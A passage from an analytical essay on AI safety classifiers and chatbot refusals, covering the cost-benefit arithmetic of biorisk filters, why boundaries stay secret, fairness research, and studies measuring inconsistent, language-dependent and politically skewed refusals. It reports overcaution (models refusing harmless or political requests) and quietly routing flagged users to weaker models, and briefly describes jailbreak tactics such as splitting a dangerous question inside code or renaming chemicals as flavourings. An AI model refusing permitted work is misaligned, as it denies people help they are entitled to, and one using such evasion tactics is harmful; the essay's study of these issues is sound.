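In the first row of the table, a flagged request has about a 0.94% chance of being malicious. Blocking it is worthwhile if answering a malicious request is more than about 105 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That threshold is low for a request that could help cause an epidemic. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one in a million answered malicious requests led to an attack that killed 100,000 people. Each such answer would cause 0.1 deaths on average. If each victim lost 40 years of life and each wrongful block wasted five minutes,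 answering a malicious request would be about 420,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The classifier would remain worthwhile even if only one in four billion of these answers led to such an attack.

The same arithmetic gives much less support to very broad blocks. If the company blocked all million requests, it would catch the remaining five malicious ones, but it would also block another 989,901 harmless ones, or nearly 198,000 for each extra malicious one. On the same assumptions, blocking everything would be worthwhile only if more than about one in two million answers to malicious requests led to an attack. The five requests that got past the classifier might come from the most skilled attackers, which would strengthen the case for blocking them. But to justify a broader filter, a company needs to show what the extra breadth catches, not just that some filtering is worthwhile.

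Nobody knows the real probabilities, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Taken at face value, the increase is about 1,200 expected deaths a year. A filter that prevented even a small fraction of those deaths could justify wasting a lot of users' time.

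Those estimates are uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly reduced their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. Generalist forecasters with strong track records had predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the experts' figures.

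The harm from a wrongful block also varies. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about fraud: a bank can tolerate more false alarms if each one only means a phone call before a large transfer. Falling back to a weaker model may barely affect a student, but it could slow someone developing a vaccine that would save lives, so the five-minute figure may be far too low.

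A test that catches more threats can produce too many false alarms to be acceptable. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. A sensitive test would catch 8 spies but also implicate 1,598 loyal employees. A less sensitive test would implicate only 39 loyal employees but miss 8 spies. The council found both options unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy, and advised that if agencies used the test at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

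That advice applies to AI companies too. A weak signal may justify sending a biology question to another model, but not closing the user's account. A company can also follow a crude check with a better one. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which made the final decision. The first classifier could be oversensitive because its false alarms only led to a second check.

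The calculation so far treats each wrongful block as a separate nuisance. If Tyler or Robinson and Darley are right, thousands of wrongful blocks may also make users less honest about their purposes or less willing to support safety rules, and the company should count that harm too. If the danger is as great as in the example, this effect would have to be very large to make the 1% filter a mistake. A much smaller effect could be enough to rule out a broader filter that catches few additional attackers.

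### Why similar requests may need different answers

People who defend broad safeguards also doubt that users can always tell whether refusals are inconsistent. In dual-use research, two requests can look nearly identical and carry very different risks. For example, a question about how scientists weaken a virus to make a live vaccine may differ by only a few words from one about how the weakened virus could regain its strength. A user who gets an answer to the first and a refusal to the second may see only that both concern the same vaccine.

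The rest of the conversation can matter as well. The answer to a question about growing cells may be harmless alone but supply the last missing step after nine other questions. Two people who send the same final question could therefore deserve different answers, though neither can see the other's conversation.

Sometimes the risk of answering a question depends on who is asking. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If so, the wording of a request is poor evidence of its purpose. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards, so an approved scientist may get an answer that an unapproved user asking the same question does not. Schauer might recognise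 this as an exception to a crude rule, granted by someone other than the person who wants the answer.

These arguments justify different answers only where the risks differ. If the company never checks whether its system responds to real differences in risk, "dual-use" can become an excuse for plain errors.

### Why companies may keep exact boundaries secret

If a company published the exact point at which its classifier blocks a request, honest users could more easily avoid false positives, but attackers could ask for everything just short of the limit or break a forbidden question into permitted parts. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who hid pieces of a dangerous question in a long stretch of computer code and asked the model to reassemble them, and others who told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings.

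Attackers can find weak points without a published boundary, but it takes work. In tests of one of Anthropic's earlier systems, testers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these let testers get fairly detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. Precise information about what the system blocked would probably have shortened the search.

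A general rule can be public while its exact boundary stays secret. Tax authorities publish the law without revealing precisely how they choose which returns to audit. An AI company could similarly announce that it restricts virology and toxicology, with examples, without disclosing the classifier's threshold. Biologists would then know roughly which requests might be restricted, while attackers would still have to test individual requests.

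A wide safety margin can also reduce the need for secrecy. If a classifier starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, an attacker who finds the boundary has learned only how to ask harmless questions. A narrow classifier annoys fewer people, but the requests just outside its boundary are closer to dangerous, so knowing where the boundary lies is more useful to an attacker. Companies may therefore find it hard to make their safeguards both narrow and fully public.

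Secrecy makes crude rules less predictable, because users can't predict decisions from a threshold they don't know. Schauer's other reason still applies, because a fixed threshold limits discretion even when it is secret. But outsiders then have to trust that the company applies it evenly.

### Whether the alternative is a later release

People who accept broad filters argue that a heavily filtered model shouldn't be compared with the same model unfiltered, as critics usually do, because the company wouldn't have released the unfiltered model to the public. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers was to get Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). For everyone else, the alternative to using a filtered model immediately was to wait.

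On this comparison, a programmer gains from the early release and a biologist loses very little. The broad filter may frustrate her, but her flagged question went to Opus 4.8, an earlier model she would still have been using if the release had waited for a better filter. She can also use Fable 5 for other work, such as editing a grant application or analysing a budget.

The argument depends on whether the company would really have delayed the model, which outsiders can't easily check. It also gets weaker with time, because a company that needs two months to build a better classifier can defend crude blocking for those two months but not indefinitely. Defenders can point to Anthropic's narrower biology filter of August as evidence that the broad one gave the company time for useful work. Critics can reply that the company itself came to consider most of the original biology fallbacks unnecessary.

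The comparison doesn't justify new restrictions on a model that people already use, because those users lose something they had. It may not satisfy users of a new model either. Someone whose question about protein goes to a weaker model will probably compare the reply with the one she wanted, not with the months she might have waited for a release. The restriction can therefore look arbitrary to her even if it leaves her better off than the realistic alternative.

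### The objection about random and hidden treatment

The main objection to this argument is that it defends overbroad rules but not random or concealed treatment. Schauer's defence covers a crude rule such as a restaurant's ban on all dogs. It would no longer apply if the waiter flipped a coin whenever a dog arrived, because the restaurant would then turn away some guide dogs without reliably keeping out dangerous ones.

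Randomness can make a safeguard weaker as well as less fair. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of stopping a malicious request on each independent attempt. An attacker who sends the request twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the system always treated the same request the same way, repeating it would achieve nothing. Honest users can retry too, so random refusals penalise those who respect the rule and accept the first refusal.

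Defenders can partly reply that a company can watch for accounts that keep resending dangerous requests. Some variation near a boundary is also hard to avoid, since a few changed words can push a borderline question across it. And random checks can be fair, as when the Queensland police told drivers they had picked them at random for a breath test. But the police gave every driver they stopped the same test, whereas a chatbot that answers or refuses the same question by chance makes the result itself random.

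Concealment has a stronger defence. An attacker who sees a notice learns that his request triggered the safeguard, so he can change the wording and try again. If the company quietly gave a weaker answer instead, he might not realise he needed to, and he would find it harder to locate the filter's boundary. The company could then perhaps use a narrower filter that affected fewer people.

But hidden treatment also makes each false positive more harmful. An honest biologist who sees a refusal can reword the question, appeal or consult a colleague. If she unknowingly receives a worse answer, she may rely on it in an experiment. Once users learn that a company does this, even those whose questions are never filtered have reason to doubt the answers they get. This concern arose in the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. In Elkan's terms, F is higher, so the company needs a higher probability of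 malice before it intervenes. A threshold low enough to justify only a visible block may therefore be too low for hidden treatment.

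## The view that user acceptance matters little

On the view that user acceptance matters little, AI safeguards work equally well whether or not users agree with them. If a chatbot refuses to tell a man how to make a nerve agent, he may think the rule is idiotic, but he still doesn't have the instructions. Users who find restrictions arbitrary may complain or cancel their subscriptions, and the company will want to respond, but proponents of this view see that as a customer-service problem that doesn't weaken the safeguards.

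Support for this view comes from legal scholarship on how software controls people, and from psychological research on why people call decisions unfair.

### Laws need obedience, but locks don't

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. Online, the equivalent of architecture is software, which Lessig calls code. Architecture can prevent an act directly, as when a brick wall keeps a burglar out, whereas a law against burglary threatens punishment afterwards.

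In *Code*, Lessig (2006) contrasts laws with locks. A law needs police, prosecutors and courts to enforce it, and people have to know about it before it can influence them. A lock works without any of these, even on a thief who doesn't realise the door is locked. Many people obey laws without thinking about punishment because they have made the rules their own, but Lessig points out that this takes work. That work is presumably harder when the rules look arbitrary.

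AI companies use both kinds of control. A usage policy is like a law, since people can break it and face a ban later. A safety classifier is more like a lock, since it withholds the answer and users can't choose to ignore it and accept the consequences. Tyler's theory explains why drivers obey police officers they respect, but a classifier can block an answer whether or not the user respects it.

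Automatic controls also don't depend on the people who run them. Lessig gives the example of American nuclear missiles, which were originally designed to be launched by crews in the silos when ordered. Tests suggested that this was unreliable, because each crew member had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to a single button would have been more reliable but would have removed a check on a bad order. A classifier removes the same kind of check. A librarian would probably explain what protein is even if her rulebook forbade it, but Fable 5's classifier sent the question to a weaker model.

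People may not notice this kind of control. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, argues that it changes the conditions in which people act instead of giving them a rule to think about. Users can't resent a restriction they never notice, which fits the view that their acceptance doesn't matter. But they also can't report its mistakes, and Tien treats this invisibility as a danger to the idea of law.

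A model that refuses at random is a faulty safeguard, and a company would want to fix it even if it cared nothing for its users' opinions.

### Where safeguards still depend on users

The comparison works best for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. For dual-use requests, such as a question about overdoses, the company needs to know something about the user, but it can't see whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking. Lessig described a similar problem with pornography. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him a magazine, but a 1990s website had no easy way to tell.

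The company could block the question for everyone, which requires no honesty from users but turns the nurse away. Or it could take account of what people say about themselves, which helps the nurse but works only if most people tell the truth. So the narrower a company wants its safeguards to be, the more they depend on users' honesty. Checking credentials, as Anthropic does for life scientists, reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, because it is easier to confirm where someone works than what they plan to do.

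Poisoners will lie about being nurses in any case. If ordinary users stop taking the rules seriously, they may also falsely claim to be nurses, and the company would then learn very little from the claim. That would be a real loss for safety, but it would only happen if many people with nothing to hide lied.

Users can also go elsewhere. Lessig imagines a gambling site in Minnesota after the state bans gambling. The site moves its server to Chicago and, when prosecutors there take an interest, to the Cayman Islands, while its customers in Minnesota keep gambling almost as before. With AI, the users themselves can move to a company with weaker safeguards or to a model they run on their own computers, and the original company's filter can't block the requests they send there.

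When users leave because refusals annoy them, the direct risk to safety is small, because most of them are harmless. If a gardener switches chatbots after a refusal about weedkiller, nobody is in greater danger. People with bad intentions have a reason to look for a less restricted model even if the restrictions are fair. The indirect effects are more worrying, because if enough harmless users leave, the careful company loses money to less careful ones, and its competitors learn that safeguards drive customers away. How serious this is depends on how many people leave because of refusals rather than price or quality.

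Lessig's answer to the gambling problem was for states to agree to enforce one another's rules. A site in New York would turn away gamblers from Minnesota, and Minnesota would do something for New York in return. Governments could likewise require all AI companies to have certain safeguards, which would leave fewer alternatives for users who want to avoid them. But Lessig also stressed that laws come from political action, and only political action can stop them. A safeguard that works without its users' consent may therefore still need voters' consent before governments require it of every company.

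Few people are likely to choose a candidate because a chatbot wouldn't discuss weedkiller. But legislators who associate AI safety with blocked homework questions may be less interested in extending it. Here the customer-service view has to assume that people will keep chatbot refusals separate from AI safety policy in their minds.

### Whether people mind the rule or the result

The psychological argument is that people judge a rule largely by whether it gives them what they want, which psychologists call outcome favourability. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

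Complaints about inconsistency might therefore be complaints about refusals. A chatbot is equally inconsistent whether it answers a question on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday or does the reverse, but the first is much more likely to draw an angry post. Hardly anyone protests when a chatbot answers a question it previously refused. Users who point to an earlier answer may simply be using the best available argument for getting another one.

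If that is right, making a system more consistent won't make users happier. A company could be perfectly consistent by refusing the question on both days, but the user would then lose the one answer she got. Only refusing less often would help, and the company may have good reasons not to do that.

Tyler's Chicago study seems to contradict this, since favourable results added very little once Tyler had allowed for perceived fairness. But that comparison misses any effect that results have on perceived fairness itself. A driver who gets a ticket may decide the officer was unfair because of the ticket, and the analysis would then attribute the driver's anger to unfair treatment. To test this, researchers have to control both the result and the procedure themselves.

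### Moral convictions and fair trials

The psychologists Linda Skitka and David Houston used made-up newspaper reports of a murder trial to study moral mandates, Skitka's term for strong attitudes that people regard as part of being a decent person. They predicted that someone with a moral mandate about a result would care little about how an authority reached it.

In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) gave each of 136 students one of twelve versions of a report on a criminal case. The defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or neither, and readers learned things the police didn't know, such as that he had bragged to friends about the killings. The jury either convicted or acquitted him. The detective was honest with the magistrate about his informer in half the versions and lied to get a search warrant in the other half.

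When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, whether the verdict was correct explained 41% of the variation in how fair they thought the outcome was, and the detective's conduct explained 3%. When guilt was unclear, the verdict made no significant difference. The detective's conduct then explained 8%, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The verdict also changed readers' views of the procedure. They rated a guilty man's trial as less fair if the jury acquitted him, even though the investigation and trial were the same. This is the indirect effect that could have gone undetected in Chicago.

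A second experiment, with 123 students, used a more extreme contrast. Either a court tried the defendant and sentenced him to death, or a victim's father shot him on the way into the courthouse. Readers who knew he was guilty thought his death about equally fair in both cases, and readers who knew he was innocent thought it about equally unfair. Only readers who were unsure of his guilt clearly preferred the trial.

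An innocent user whose question a chatbot refuses is in a similar position to the readers with inside knowledge, because she knows she meant no harm. She sees the refusal as a mistake, and a courteous explanation may do little to change that. Someone who only reads about the refusal can't be sure what she intended, so he has more reason to ask whether the company had a sensible procedure. Explanations and appeals may therefore reassure the public more than they reassure the users they are meant for.

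Moral convictions can also work in a company's favour. Someone who believes that no machine should ever help build a biological weapon may forgive a clumsy filter as long as it blocks that help. A drugs worker who believes that withholding facts about overdoses leads to deaths will object to a refusal to provide them. Applying the rules more consistently would not change either person's view much.

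These experiments differ from a case in which an AI refuses to answer a question about weedkiller. Murder and execution arouse much stronger convictions. The students were also judging someone else's fate, and they rated fairness but had no rule to obey. Skitka's wider research has some of the same limits. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended the conclusion that people's earlier views of a procedure have little effect on how they judge morally important decisions, but accepted that those views sometimes predict how fair the procedure seems afterwards.

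The customer-service view has a larger problem. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, report that when people have strong moral convictions about an issue, whether an authority reaches the result they consider morally right affects how legitimate they later think it is. So even if the drugs worker's complaint is entirely about the refusal, she may still come to see the company's authority as less legitimate.

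### Why procedure matters most after a refusal

People can care about both the result of a decision and how it was made. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples from laboratories, courts and workplaces. Most commonly, fair procedure mattered more to people who got a bad result than to those who got what they wanted.

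In one of the experiments they describe, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg had people do a clerical task and paid some of them less than their work deserved. He also varied how validly he measured their performance and how considerately the experimenter treated them. People stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Theft is closer to the question about AI than a rating of fairness is, because it involves breaking a rule.

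A refusal is a bad result, so by this reasoning users should care about procedure precisely when the chatbot refuses. That would also explain why people complain about inconsistency only when it goes against them. The complaint may be sincere, and the refusal may have made them look for a reason. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because the studies they reviewed measured such different reactions, so their review doesn't show how much a fair procedure would offset a refusal.

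Later reviews also suggest that the effects coexist. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), which combined 183 studies of fairness at work, found that different kinds of fairness overlapped but that each helped explain people's judgments. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it, for example by cooperating or retaliating. Explanations would not have these effects if only results mattered to people.

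None of this research isolates the effect of inconsistency. Brockner and Wiesenfeld count consistency as only one part of procedural justice, and the studies they reviewed varied the parts in many combinations. People might care a great deal about respect and very little about whether a chatbot gives the same reply twice.

### An experiment to separate the two complaints

A survey can't settle whether people dislike the refusals themselves or their inconsistency, because a system that refuses more often also gives people more chances to notice a contradiction. Researchers would need to keep the number of refusals the same and vary only how consistent they are.

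Existing experiments come close to testing the effect of arbitrary refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a series of 18 questions with an AI system's replies. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. But the researchers rotated the refusals evenly across the questions, so no participant saw a system with a recognisable rule. The system also refused for lack of knowledge, not for safety. The study can show the effects of more refusals and of explanations, but not the effect of how arbitrary the refusals are.

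In a suitable experiment, each participant could ask an AI system 20 questions, and the system would refuse the same four harmless questions about household chemicals for everyone. For one group, the other 16 would cover unrelated subjects and the system would answer them all, so it would appear to have a strict but consistent rule about chemicals. For the other group, four of those 16 would be equally harmless questions about household chemicals that asked for different facts, and the system would answer them.

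Both groups would then get the same four refusals and the same number of answers. The groups should react alike if people dislike only refusals, but the second should react worse if people also dislike inconsistency, even though its system is more permissive about chemicals. The researchers would have to check beforehand that people found the two sets of answers equally useful, and afterwards that the second group had noticed the contradiction.

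Repeating the test with two refusals and with six would show whether the number or the pattern of refusals matters more. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that the pattern should matter more when there are more refusals. The researchers could also show some people that the system had refused to answer a stranger's question right after answering the same question for them, so that any objection could hardly be about their own result.

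The researchers should measure more than satisfaction, since everyone agrees that arbitrary refusals annoy people. They should also ask participants whether the company has a right to set such rules and whether an AI system should refuse to help with nerve agents. To measure behaviour, they could ask about qualifications in an apparently unrelated survey, then weeks later offer extra paid questions to people who say they have a chemistry qualification. If the second group were angrier but just as honest, and supported the nerve agent rule just as firmly, the customer-service view would have passed a serious test.

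The effect could well be small. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The study would also measure only reactions to a single session, whereas contempt for rules might take months to build up. An AI company could run a longer version on real users. For half of them, it could store its decision on whether to answer each harmless question and repeat that decision whenever the question came back. It would also adjust the system so that both halves had the same share of questions unanswered.

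## How inconsistent AI restrictions are in practice

Some of the Australian nursing home directors saw inconsistency where there was very little. AI users could be making the same mistake, so researchers have tested the models. They send a request many times, reword it without changing its meaning, change its language or the person it names, or send it again months later. The model is inconsistent if its decision changes because of something that shouldn't matter.

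These tests produce thousands of replies, so researchers often use a second AI model, called a judge, to identify the refusals. Refusals aren't always obvious, because instead of declining outright, a model may answer only half the question or add so many warnings that the answer is hard to find.

### Sending the same request again

A setting called the temperature controls how random a chatbot's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it more often picks a less likely one. A number called the random seed determines how these random choices turn out, so changing it can change the response.

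*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests did not get the same decision all 20 times.

Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 replies that received the most common label. If a model refuses a request 15 times, partly answers it three times and fully answers it twice, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, and 14.3% of requests were unstable on Llama. Another 17.7% of requests received more than one label, but at least 16 of their 20 replies had the same one.

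Those figures depend on the judge, which was a larger Llama model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same replies, the share of requests with a changed decision fell from 32% to 27.3%. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five word-for-word identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet Haiku labelled them differently for nine of those requests. Some of the measured inconsistency therefore comes from the judge. But across the two models whose replies both judges labelled, 17.5% of requests still got mixed decisions when Larsen counted only replies on which the judges agreed, down from 26.8%.

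How Larsen counted partial answers mattered even more. Across all four models, decisions changed on an average of 24.9% of requests, but on 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals. Lower temperatures also reduced inconsistency. With Haiku as the judge, changing only the seed altered Llama's decisions on 23.6% of requests at a temperature of one and 5.1% at zero.

A user who asks twice is much less likely to see a contradiction than a researcher who asks 20 times. If 19 of 20 replies agree, two replies picked at random will differ only 10% of the time. Llama's average index was 0.944 with Haiku as judge, which implies that two random replies to the same request would get different labels 6% to 11% of the time. That is still a lot for a safety rule, but far below 27.3%.

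Instability also varied by topic. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm. Users probably disagree most about refusals in those areas.

All four models were small, and Larsen's requests were harmful. Occasionally answering a harmful request is a safety failure, whereas perceived arbitrariness mostly concerns refusals of harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides better evidence on both points. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,063 prompts, most of them harmless and the rest controversial, to each of six commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused 4,518 times, or in about 11% of responses.

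Jordan then sent each refused prompt to the same model four more times. In about 400 cases, or 9%, the model refused on some attempts but not others. The number ranged from 9 for one model to 144 for another.

At least 1% of the combinations of prompt and model produced mixed decisions. The true figure is probably higher, because Jordan didn't repeat prompts that a model had answered the first time, and the model might have refused some of them on another try. Jordan also excluded blocks by the companies' classifiers, so the results cover only the models' own refusals. Someone using a product with a sensitive classifier could have a worse experience.

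### Rewording the request

People who meet a refusal often rephrase their request, so they may notice inconsistencies between wordings more often than random differences in responses to the same wording. An overall refusal rate can hide inconsistencies between wordings. Suppose researchers write 200 harmless questions in five wordings each, and two models each refuse 50 of the 1,000 requests, or 5%. One model refuses every wording of ten questions, so its responses are consistent across wordings. The other refuses just one wording each of 50 questions, so its responses are inconsistent on a quarter of the 200 questions.

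In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) use the term "semantic confusion" for cases where a model refuses one wording of a harmless request but accepts another with a similar meaning. They took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of needless refusals and generated rewordings of each, using automatic checks to keep the meaning similar and the content harmless. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted.

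They then scored each pair on how far the words differ in meaning, how much the model's confidence in predicting each word changes, and how much harder one prompt is for the model to predict than the other. A refused prompt's confusion index is its average score over the five pairs. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refusals with an index of at least 0.75.

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7% of prompts (499 and 500, respectively). But 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold, compared with two of Qwen's. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would have thought the models equally good.

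That contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The threshold was just above Mistral's average index of 0.737 and well above Qwen's of 0.670, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the ratio greatly. The index also measures how differently a model processes two similar prompts, rather than counting contradictions. A simpler measure, closer to what users experience, would be the share of questions that a model refuses in some wordings and answers in others. Most of the models in this study were small, and the larger ones, such as OpenAI's o3, are now old.

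Some evidence on more recent models comes from larger changes of wording. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested four leading models with requests for dishonest debating tricks, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. When the request came from someone running a political campaign and named the trick, GPT-5.5 refused every time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 85% of the time. When asked to act as a debate coach producing examples for students, GPT-5.5 never refused and Claude refused 0.6% of the time.

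The claim under debate had little effect on refusal rates, which stayed between 19% and 30% across 80 claims ranging from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat".

These requests serve different purposes, one a campaign and the other a classroom, and the coaching answers usually labelled the trick as a trick. But the model can't check whether the stated purpose is real. A campaign worker who finds that the coaching version works learns that the rule depends on a phrase, and may not take it very seriously afterwards.

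A respectable context can also make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that mentioning a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on French prompts about violence from 15% to 40%. The effect was much weaker on a small Gemma model and almost absent on Qwen 3. A court clerk asking Llama such questions would therefore get fewer refusals if she didn't mention her job. The study covers only small models, so it doesn't show that leading ones behave this way.

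### Changing the language or the person

The largest gaps between languages also come from small models. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 prompts in English but only 7% of them in Somali. By contrast, *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to larger commercial models in nine languages and found hardly any refusals. GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions, and the older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and less in the other languages. The *HealMed* results don't prove that newer models are free of these gaps, because ordinary medical questions give a model much less reason to refuse.

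*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) used more contentious requests, in which people wanted help gaining power or taking it from others. Averaged across models, refusal rates in eight languages stayed within five percentage points of one another for each type of request. Individual models showed larger gaps, but they tended to differ in which languages they refused most often, so the gaps largely cancelled out. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular model will refuse someone writing in Hindi.

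Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person who stood to lose power. When the two sides were American and Chinese, the swap changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 points.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found much larger gaps. In March 2026 the board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places, repeating each request five times. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% about places that punish criticism of the authorities.

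The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, refusing 23% of requests for the first and 24% for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the first and 59% for the second. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The table shows, for each of nine leaders, how many of the five protest flyers Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

| Leader | Flyers written out of five |
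|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 5 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 1 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 |

Chance mattered for leaders with middling refusal rates, such as Ishiba, since the model wrote a flyer about him on some attempts and refused on others. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between Trump and Xi. Speech laws can't fully explain the refusals either, because Taiwan has free speech and the model still refused four of the five requests about Lai.

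The board used English prompts sent from Australia, accessed the models directly instead of through chatbot apps, and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters. Developers have also released newer models since March.

### Repeating the test over months

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested whether restrictions change without an announcement. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and the death penalty. Wikipedia is public and fairly neutral, so a model should have little reason to refuse.

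GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages on average, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and GPT-5 1.2%. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent, refusing a page in one round and repeating it in another for 5.6% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5 and 0.2% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused about twice as many pages as GPT-5, but they were nearly always the same pages from round to round. Many of them concerned Chinese politics, so consistent refusals don't show that the rule behind them is good.

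Some changes coincided with political news. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion the same week Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills. Those two pages alone raised its refusal rate for the topic from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards.

To check that the earlier results weren't due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. An auditor who sends each page only once can easily mistake a chance result for a policy, or miss a policy altogether.

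Even with the repeats, the timing doesn't show that the Texas bill caused the change. Dai and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, while GPT-5's did not rise. With about ten pages on each topic, GPT-4.1's increase amounts to roughly four pages, and they didn't report similar repeats for these pages.

### What one user would notice

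Most users would never detect the smaller differences. Suppose models refuse 20% of requests from one nationality and 21.7% from another. That 1.7-point gap is as large as any that Martorell and colleagues measured between the American and Chinese sides. Someone comparing two separate batches of requests would need about 9,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An auditor would need fewer by changing only the nationality in otherwise identical requests, but no ordinary user will do that.

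Changes over time are also hard for users to spot, because few people keep a record of a chatbot's past answers. Even researchers struggle to afford regular monitoring. Dai and colleagues estimated that monitoring three models weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating every query to measure random variation could multiply the cost by a hundred.

GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or cut out graphic passages instead of repeating the page. People who only wanted to know about the subject might not notice that this was a refusal, though anyone who wanted the exact text would.

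Users can find large differences with very little testing. Two requests, one about Trump and one about Xi, would usually have exposed the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences between companies are just as easy to find. Grok 4.3 refused 0.1% of Kanke's requests and GPT-5.5 refused 53%, so a user with both apps would notice the difference within minutes. She might reasonably conclude that the companies have different policies, but she might also conclude that the stricter policy is pointless.

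Users can also notice inconsistency that auditors miss, because most audits use short, isolated requests sent directly to the model. Users hold long conversations, upload files and use apps with classifiers, any of which can trigger a block that a standard test would never produce.

### How rare errors become widely known

Even rare refusals can become widely known. If people ask a chatbot ten million medical questions a day and it refuses 0.06% of them, the rate *HealMed* found for GPT-5.4, it refuses about 6,000 questions a day. If users post screenshots of one in a thousand of those refusals, six appear every day, and a single funny or infuriating one can reach a million people.

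People who see a screenshot of a refusal can't tell whether the chatbot refuses that question always, half the time or once in 10,000 times. They usually can't see the earlier conversation either, or how many times the user tried before getting a ridiculous reply. Fable 5's fallback on a question about protein is the kind of case that spreads, but nobody posts the sensible answers. A company could therefore halve its false positives without users noticing, as long as there were still enough bad examples to share.

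News reports can have a similar effect even when the underlying research is careful. The Oversight Board analysed 13,524 replies from ten models. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by reporting that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. The contrast was real, but Claude was one of the models with the widest gaps. A reader could easily conclude that all chatbots behave like this, but GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries almost identically.

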